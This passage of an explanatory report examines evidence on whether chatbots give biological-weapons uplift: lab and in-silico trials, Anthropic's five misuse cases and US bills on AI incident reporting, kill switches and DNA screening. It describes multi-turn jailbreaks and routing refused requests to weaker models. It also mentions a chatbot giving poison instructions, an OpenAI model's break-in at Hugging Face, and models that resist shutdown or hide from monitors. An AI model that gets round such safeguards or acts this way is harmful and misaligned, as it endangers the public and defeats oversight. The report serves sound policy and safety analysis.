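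Newer models do not resolve the question either. The investigation cites a report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological prompts. Older models also remain available. When reporters asked Claude about a crop disease, a topic Anthropic had restricted at Esvelt's prompting, it refused and suggested an earlier version, which then discussed the disease in detail. Sanderford said this was intentional, because older models are less likely to give harmful information. That makes sense if the older model has much less information to give, but in this case it evidently had a good deal.

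### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The transcripts have no comparison group, so they cannot settle the question of uplift. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher who helped run the largest laboratory trial so far described this question as whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 153 people into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 people had the internet with AI tools blocked. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

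The participants had at most two weeks of experience with the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so these "novices" were not typical members of the public. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots before the researchers assigned them to groups.

The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to work out which supplies to request. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

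The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either.

These results are good evidence against a very large effect, but they do not rule out a moderate one. The completion rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from chatbots cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to multiplying them by 2.6.

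The uncertainty is so wide because almost everyone failed. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with chatbots. Given how few succeeded, they later calculated that if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% (5 of 76 people) to about 12%, an increase the trial would probably have missed.

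Several secondary results favoured the chatbots. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the chatbot group finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but that comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, possibly for different reasons in the two groups.

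Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the main results. The chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but the steps are not independent, since people who are ahead at one tend to be ahead at the next. Together, the secondary results suggest a modest benefit.

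#### Why the chatbots helped so little

The participants' opinions support Palacios. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because a video shows what careful laboratory work looks like. Participants with chatbots lost confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks, while those without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch. They often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. The chatbot group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but, because of these mistakes, was no more likely to request the right ones. Those who used the chatbots most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

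Nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks within eight weeks, five of them without any AI, which is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' claim that such work always takes years of experience. However, the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and let participants do each task separately. An attacker would have to find a laboratory, obtain the materials and make every stage work together, and the trial did not test whether a chatbot helps with any of that.

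#### What the trial implies for Cisco's result

The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so participants were roughly like users whose chatbot's filters had already failed. Most still got little practical benefit. Getting past the filters in five turns would probably not have helped a novice much in the laboratory in mid-2025.

That conclusion may already be out of date. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in August, about two weeks before the trial ended. By the time of the July 2026 reports, OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because the models are improving and people are getting better at using them.

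The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies would benefit from a reassuring result. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure before the trial began, which made it hard to switch to a more convenient one later.

Specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected more from the chatbots, predicting in a survey success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with chatbots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, so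 they evidently think novices' laboratory skill is only one part of the risk.

### Evidence that points the other way

Chatbots help novices far more when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without chatbots on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts who had only the internet had attempted four of the sets, and the novices with chatbots did better than them on three of those four.

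The two studies are compatible. A chatbot can supply much of the knowledge that a novice lacks, but whatever else the novice lacks becomes apparent in the laboratory. This supports Relman and Esvelt on the value of the information and Palacios on what it takes to use it. Which matters more depends on how much of a weapons project is planning and how much is laboratory work.

Zhang also found that the models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give. Participants in the laboratory trial seem to have had the same difficulty. The benefit could therefore grow even if the models do not improve, as people learn to ask better questions or let the models do more of the work on their own.

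In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. They were ordinary users, unlike Cisco's professional testers, who needed up to five turns of gradual steering. Developers deliberately allow a good deal of dual-use information, and the participants were describing their own impressions, so the figure is less alarming than it first appears. Still, it suggests that safeguards were not much of an obstacle for people working on these problems.

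Developers' own assessments have also become less reassuring. In its tests of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found uplift in the form of capabilities that a malicious person "could not find anywhere else". If that is correct, the old argument that chatbots only repeat public information no longer holds for Anthropic's strongest products. Anthropic was assessing what the model can do, not what its safeguards let through.

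AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could change the results further. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents make specialised biological software easier for novices to use and let experts test many more designs. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have been studying whether agents reduce the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The participants in the laboratory trial had to ask for help and then judge the answer themselves. An agent that chose the right software and checked its own output would prevent some of the mistakes that held them back, but they would still have to do all the manual work.

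### Anthropic's five cases

The strongest evidence about trained users comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The scientists were in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service and had reached Claude through intermediaries or by hiding their location. Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, and said it was not accusing them of intending harm.

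| Subject of the research | What Claude contributed | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | Editing of later research documents | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
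| Animal venoms, with painkillers as the stated goal | A catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them | Let most of the work through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Research help and progress reports | Let most of the work through |

The first project worried Anthropic partly because the scientists planned to do it at a military research institute. In the last project, the researcher told Claude to describe the toxins only vaguely. But all five projects were dual-use.

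#### Whether these were weapons projects

In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reports the views of two experts who read the report before its release. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former senior Pentagon official, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the CDC, considered the report real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly seeking help from AI.

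Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder, a physician who writes about public health, that nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know what the scientists had published, who funded them, and whether there was other evidence that their country had such a programme. The viruses were current public-health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. The US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops.

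Koblentz thought the scientists may have tried to hide because they were secretly working on weapons, or just because they wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate scientists getting around a regional block.

Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better than Weber's description, which assumes that someone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone did. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

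Gounder points out that when Claude refused requests in the first case, the intermediary sent them to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not name that model or report whether it answered. The platform's operator also regained access to Claude within days of being banned. One company's refusal may do little more than delay a determined group with technical help.

### What tests on novices miss

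The scientists in these cases already had the training that the novices lacked, and several probably had laboratories too, so Palacios' objection about the Swiss watch does not apply to them. A trial in which novices fail can show that chatbots do not replace laboratory skill, but it cannot measure how much chatbots help someone who already has that skill.

The scientists also used Claude to plan studies, analyse data, write software and draft applications. Such help could speed up a real research programme, but the laboratory trial, which counted people who completed a task, was not designed to detect it.

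It is unclear how much Claude speeds up a project. If a two-year project includes a month of writing the grant application, cutting that month to an hour would shorten the project by only about 4%. The benefit would be much greater if the application won money the group would not otherwise have received, or if Claude suggested an experiment nobody in the group had thought of. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged the benefit to be limited and mostly clerical, because the scientist had access only to weaker models. This is also an estimate, since Anthropic has no comparison with the same scientist working without Claude.

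Anthropic designed its biological classifier mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. The two toxin projects involved experts working on new compounds, so the classifier let most of their requests through, as intended. Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone cannot protect against this kind of use, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

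Anthropic selected these five cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such use is.

Controlled trials with experts would measure the benefit better. Anthropic has run trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and others with Claude as well. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, although even the best plans were not fully workable. These trials assessed only written plans. To find out how much AI helps people like the scientists in Anthropic's cases, researchers would have to give experienced biologists harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty and measure both the time they saved and the tasks they completed.

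## Proposed laws on reporting misuse and screening DNA orders

The July news about chatbots and biological weapons raised three questions for lawmakers: whether AI companies should have to tell the police about users who seek a weapon, whether they should have to tell the government when their models become dangerous, and whether companies that sell synthetic DNA should have to check who is buying what. CybersecAsia connected these questions to two bills in Congress and to an open letter from AI industry leaders. It described the letter as a response to the findings, but the letter and both bills predate the Wall Street Journal's investigation.

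| Date in 2026 | Event | Last recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Senate bill on screening DNA orders (S. 3741) | Pending on 12 November |
| 3–4 June | AI leaders' letter on screening DNA orders | Sent to Congress |
| 25 June | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | In committee in July |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In committee in late August |
| 25 July | Journal's investigation | |
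| 31 August | House bill on screening DNA orders (H.R. 10197) | Pending on 12 November |
| 5 November | White House policy on screening DNA orders | Takes full effect in October 2027 |

Bills that the current Congress does not enact lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors then have to start again.

Cisco published its five-turn result after the letter and the two AI bills, so the result cannot have prompted them. Cisco's general safety report of 27 May came before all three, but none of them mentions it.

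### Reporting users to the police

No federal statute requires AI companies to report users who ask how to make weapons or who describe plans that threaten the public, according to CybersecAsia. Each company decides for itself, and OpenAI refers only the cases it considers imminent and credible. Neither of the two AI bills would create a general duty to notify the police.

US law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they discover it, although they do not have to search for it. Possessing this material is a crime, so a reviewer can usually recognise a reportable case from the file alone. A similar duty for weapons would be harder to write, because asking how ricin works is legal and only the user's intention would make the question worth reporting.

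The argument for requiring chatbot companies to report misuse is based on cases like that of the ChatGPT user who asked how to make ricin and spoke of killing their parents. The police can visit such a person, warn the family and check for earlier threats, none of which a chatbot company can do. It would hardly matter for a reporting duty whether the threat came before or after the instructions, because OpenAI had a record of both.

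The main practical objection to a duty to report is false alarms. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a filter stopped 95 malicious questions and about 50,000 legitimate ones. If the law required a report for each of them, the police would soon stop reading the reports. If company staff reviewed each case first and passed on 90% of the malicious questions and 1% of the legitimate ones, the police would receive about 86 useful reports and 500 useless ones, or roughly one useful report in seven. A duty to report could therefore work if it applied only to cases that staff had confirmed. But if companies are fined for missed reports and not for needless ones, they will tend to report whenever they are in doubt.

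A reporting duty would also reduce privacy. People tell chatbots about illnesses and family quarrels, and company staff would probably read more of these conversations and pass some to the government without a court order. A novelist or a toxicology student might avoid asking legitimate questions. Some malicious users would switch to downloadable models to avoid being reported.

A duty to report only credible threats against people would cover the ricin user but not most of the hundreds of other users. A duty to report every attempt to get weapons information would also have covered Cisco's testers, who were imitating users making such attempts. Either duty would apply only after the chatbot had received the question, and often after it had answered.

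### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran, focuses more on dangerous models than on dangerous users. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have to report certain events within seven days of learning of them, or sooner if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

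CybersecAsia wrote that the most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours. That deadline applies to the Commerce Department, not the developer, and begins when the department receives the report. The department would have to inform ten people, including the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader. It would have 30 days for less urgent reports.

One category of reportable event is a capability that could give people material help, or "uplift", in developing, acquiring or using biological weapons they could not otherwise obtain, on a scale that could seriously threaten the public. A developer could argue that a forbidden answer, even an accurate one, did not meet that standard. Anthropic would find it harder to argue this about Claude Fable 5, because its own tests found significant uplift.

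The bill also covers near misses, where serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user". What the Journal described comes close to this, since ChatGPT gave some users accurate instructions and nobody has reported an attack. But OpenAI could argue that harm was never likely if the users lacked the skill, and that a poison meant for one family is not a threat to national security or to public safety on the scale the bill covers.

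Cisco's test might have led to a report too. The bill's exclusion for behaviour that appears only in evaluations covers attempts by a model to escape human control, not help with weapons. Cisco would have had no duty to report, since it did not develop the models. If it had shown OpenAI a conversation that revealed serious uplift, OpenAI would have had seven days to report it.

A report would have to describe any known safeguard failure and any suspected "threat actor". The Commerce Department could share the report with law enforcement, so the police might learn of a dangerous user, but only if the case also met the threshold for a dangerous capability.

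The public would learn much less, because reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. With some exceptions, the government also could not use them to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. These protections should make companies more candid, but outsiders would still depend on journalists and testers such as Cisco to find out how well the safeguards work. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

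None of this could have applied in time. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June. Even if the bill had become law that day, the Commerce Department would have had 180 days, until 22 December, to name the models it covered.

In his press release, carried by Capitol Releases, Moran justified the bill by emphasising AI systems that modify their own behaviour, evade human oversight and speed up their own development, rather than jailbroken chatbots.

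The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, which can include help with biological weapons, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The act defines a serious incident by the harm that follows, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. Accurate instructions that nobody used would probably not qualify, so the near-miss clause in Moran's bill goes further.

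### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran also sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu. It would require AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend a single account. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a covered AI system and offer it to others. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million, though the Department of Homeland Security could revise these definitions.

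CybersecAsia described the bill as a power to shut down systems "judged capable of causing catastrophic harm". The text is narrower. Before it issued an emergency order, the department would have to determine, in consultation with the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had already occurred. There are four kinds:

- an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
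- it conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

Companies would have to report such incidents within 15 days. A company could ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

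The definition excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing, so Cisco's result would not count. The ChatGPT users' conversations were real, but nobody has linked a death to them. A lawyer might argue that ChatGPT's disregard of OpenAI's instructions in a "high-stakes context" counts as a loss of control under the bill. This argument seems weak, because the chatbot was doing what its user wanted and had no goal of its own. The power to suspend accounts would also have made no difference, because OpenAI had already banned the users.

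The U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill is dated 23 July, two days before the Journal's investigation. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) both connect the bill to an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, which the company had disclosed earlier that week. The bill is much better suited to that kind of event than to a chatbot that answers a dangerous question. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed it as still in committee in late August.

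### How suppliers screen DNA orders

A laboratory can order DNA by sending the sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. Screening means the supplier checks the order before shipping it. Software compares the order with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also verifies who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If the software finds a match, the supplier looks more closely and may ask further questions. The supplier then either ships the order or refuses it and reports any unresolved suspicion to the authorities, keeping a record in both cases.

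A 2024 US framework allowed suppliers to exempt matching sequences that posed no known risk, according to guidance for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

A DNA supplier, unlike a chatbot, knows exactly what the customer wants to buy and where to send it, and can call the customer's institution. Dangerous orders are also rarer and more specific than dual-use questions, which makes careful checks practical.

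Some suppliers do not screen orders. A brief by ARI (2026), which campaigns for mandatory screening, cites tests in which several US companies were willing to ship genetic material from dangerous viruses without asking questions. Even a few such suppliers matter, because a buyer can seek them out. If four suppliers in five screened their orders and caught 95% of the dangerous ones, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would be caught 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.95), while a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would never be caught.

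Screening has other limits even where every supplier takes part. A customer can divide an order among several suppliers so that none sees the whole order. Laboratories can also print DNA themselves on benchtop synthesizers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it, according to a Chinese summary of a report in *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

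### What the AI leaders asked Congress to do

Directly after describing the conversations with ChatGPT's users and the five-turn result, CybersecAsia wrote that industry leaders signed their letter "in response". GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* says the letter was published late in the evening of 3 June, and Fortune (2026) covered it on 5 June. The letter therefore appeared about seven weeks before the investigation and cannot have been a response to it.

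The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the nonpartisan Institute for Progress and published the full text as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories asked Congress to make screening mandatory, both for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and for the machines that make them. Suppliers would also have to verify their customers and keep records, so that investigators could trace material back to its buyer even if no single order had looked suspicious. The signatories wanted Congress to act before its session ended, and suggested that states consider their own rules based on existing guidelines.

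Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed. They were asking Congress to regulate another industry, and a law on DNA suppliers would cost their own companies little. But leaders of DNA companies also signed, including the chief executive of Twist Bioscience. Many of the largest suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, so a legal requirement would mostly add costs for competitors that do not.

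The letter describes the evidence on present-day danger from AI as "genuinely mixed" and argues that screening is worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI. Its signatories have different views of AI. They include David Relman and Kevin Esvelt, who have both warned about chatbots, and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*.

### From voluntary screening to enforceable rules

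The US government first recommended screening DNA orders in 2010. Policy has developed unevenly since then, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). An executive order made following the guidance a condition of federal research funding, but another order in 2025 reversed this and left the rules uncertain.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a replacement. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines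 must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The earlier framework relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Under the new policy, NIST will test both the software and the suppliers, and a researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王. But he doubted NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly.

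The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, which would include somebody planning an attack at home. Esvelt hopes that suppliers who have to screen some customers will find it simpler to screen them all, but the policy doesn't require it. Gronvall also noted that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back old ones but don't have to.

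Congress could extend the rules to everyone. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding regulations. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* lists provisions for supplier audits, a way to detect split orders without exposing customers' private data, and penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks endorse the bill, according to Cotton's office.

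PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that a bipartisan House bill on the same subject followed on 31 August. It is the only bill discussed here that the July reports could have prompted, because the others came before them. But the Senate was already considering its subject in January, so the reports were at most one reason among several. The White House policy also came after July, but it carried out the 2025 executive order and was 15 months late.

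NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and aims for enactment early in the next Congress. The House has made more progress with a smaller bill on technical standards and best practices for screening. According to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025), that bill went to the Senate on 21 July.

California is considering its own screening law, Assembly Bill 1864. A signatory of the June letter argues in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that buyers could easily evade a patchwork of state rules, and that any federal standard needs audits and penalties. National rules have the same weakness because DNA suppliers operate in many countries. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules anyway to keep selling in the United States. The United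 Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening.

Screening acts when someone tries to turn a chatbot's answer into a weapon, so it would not have changed the answers that Cisco or ChatGPT's users obtained. But it would still work if every chatbot's safeguards failed or if the user had a downloaded model with none. This makes it a good complement to refusal training and classifiers in guarding against viruses that an attacker would have to build from synthetic DNA. It would have done little about most of the requests the Journal described, which were for poisons. Ricin, for example, occurs naturally in a plant, so making it doesn't require ordering DNA.
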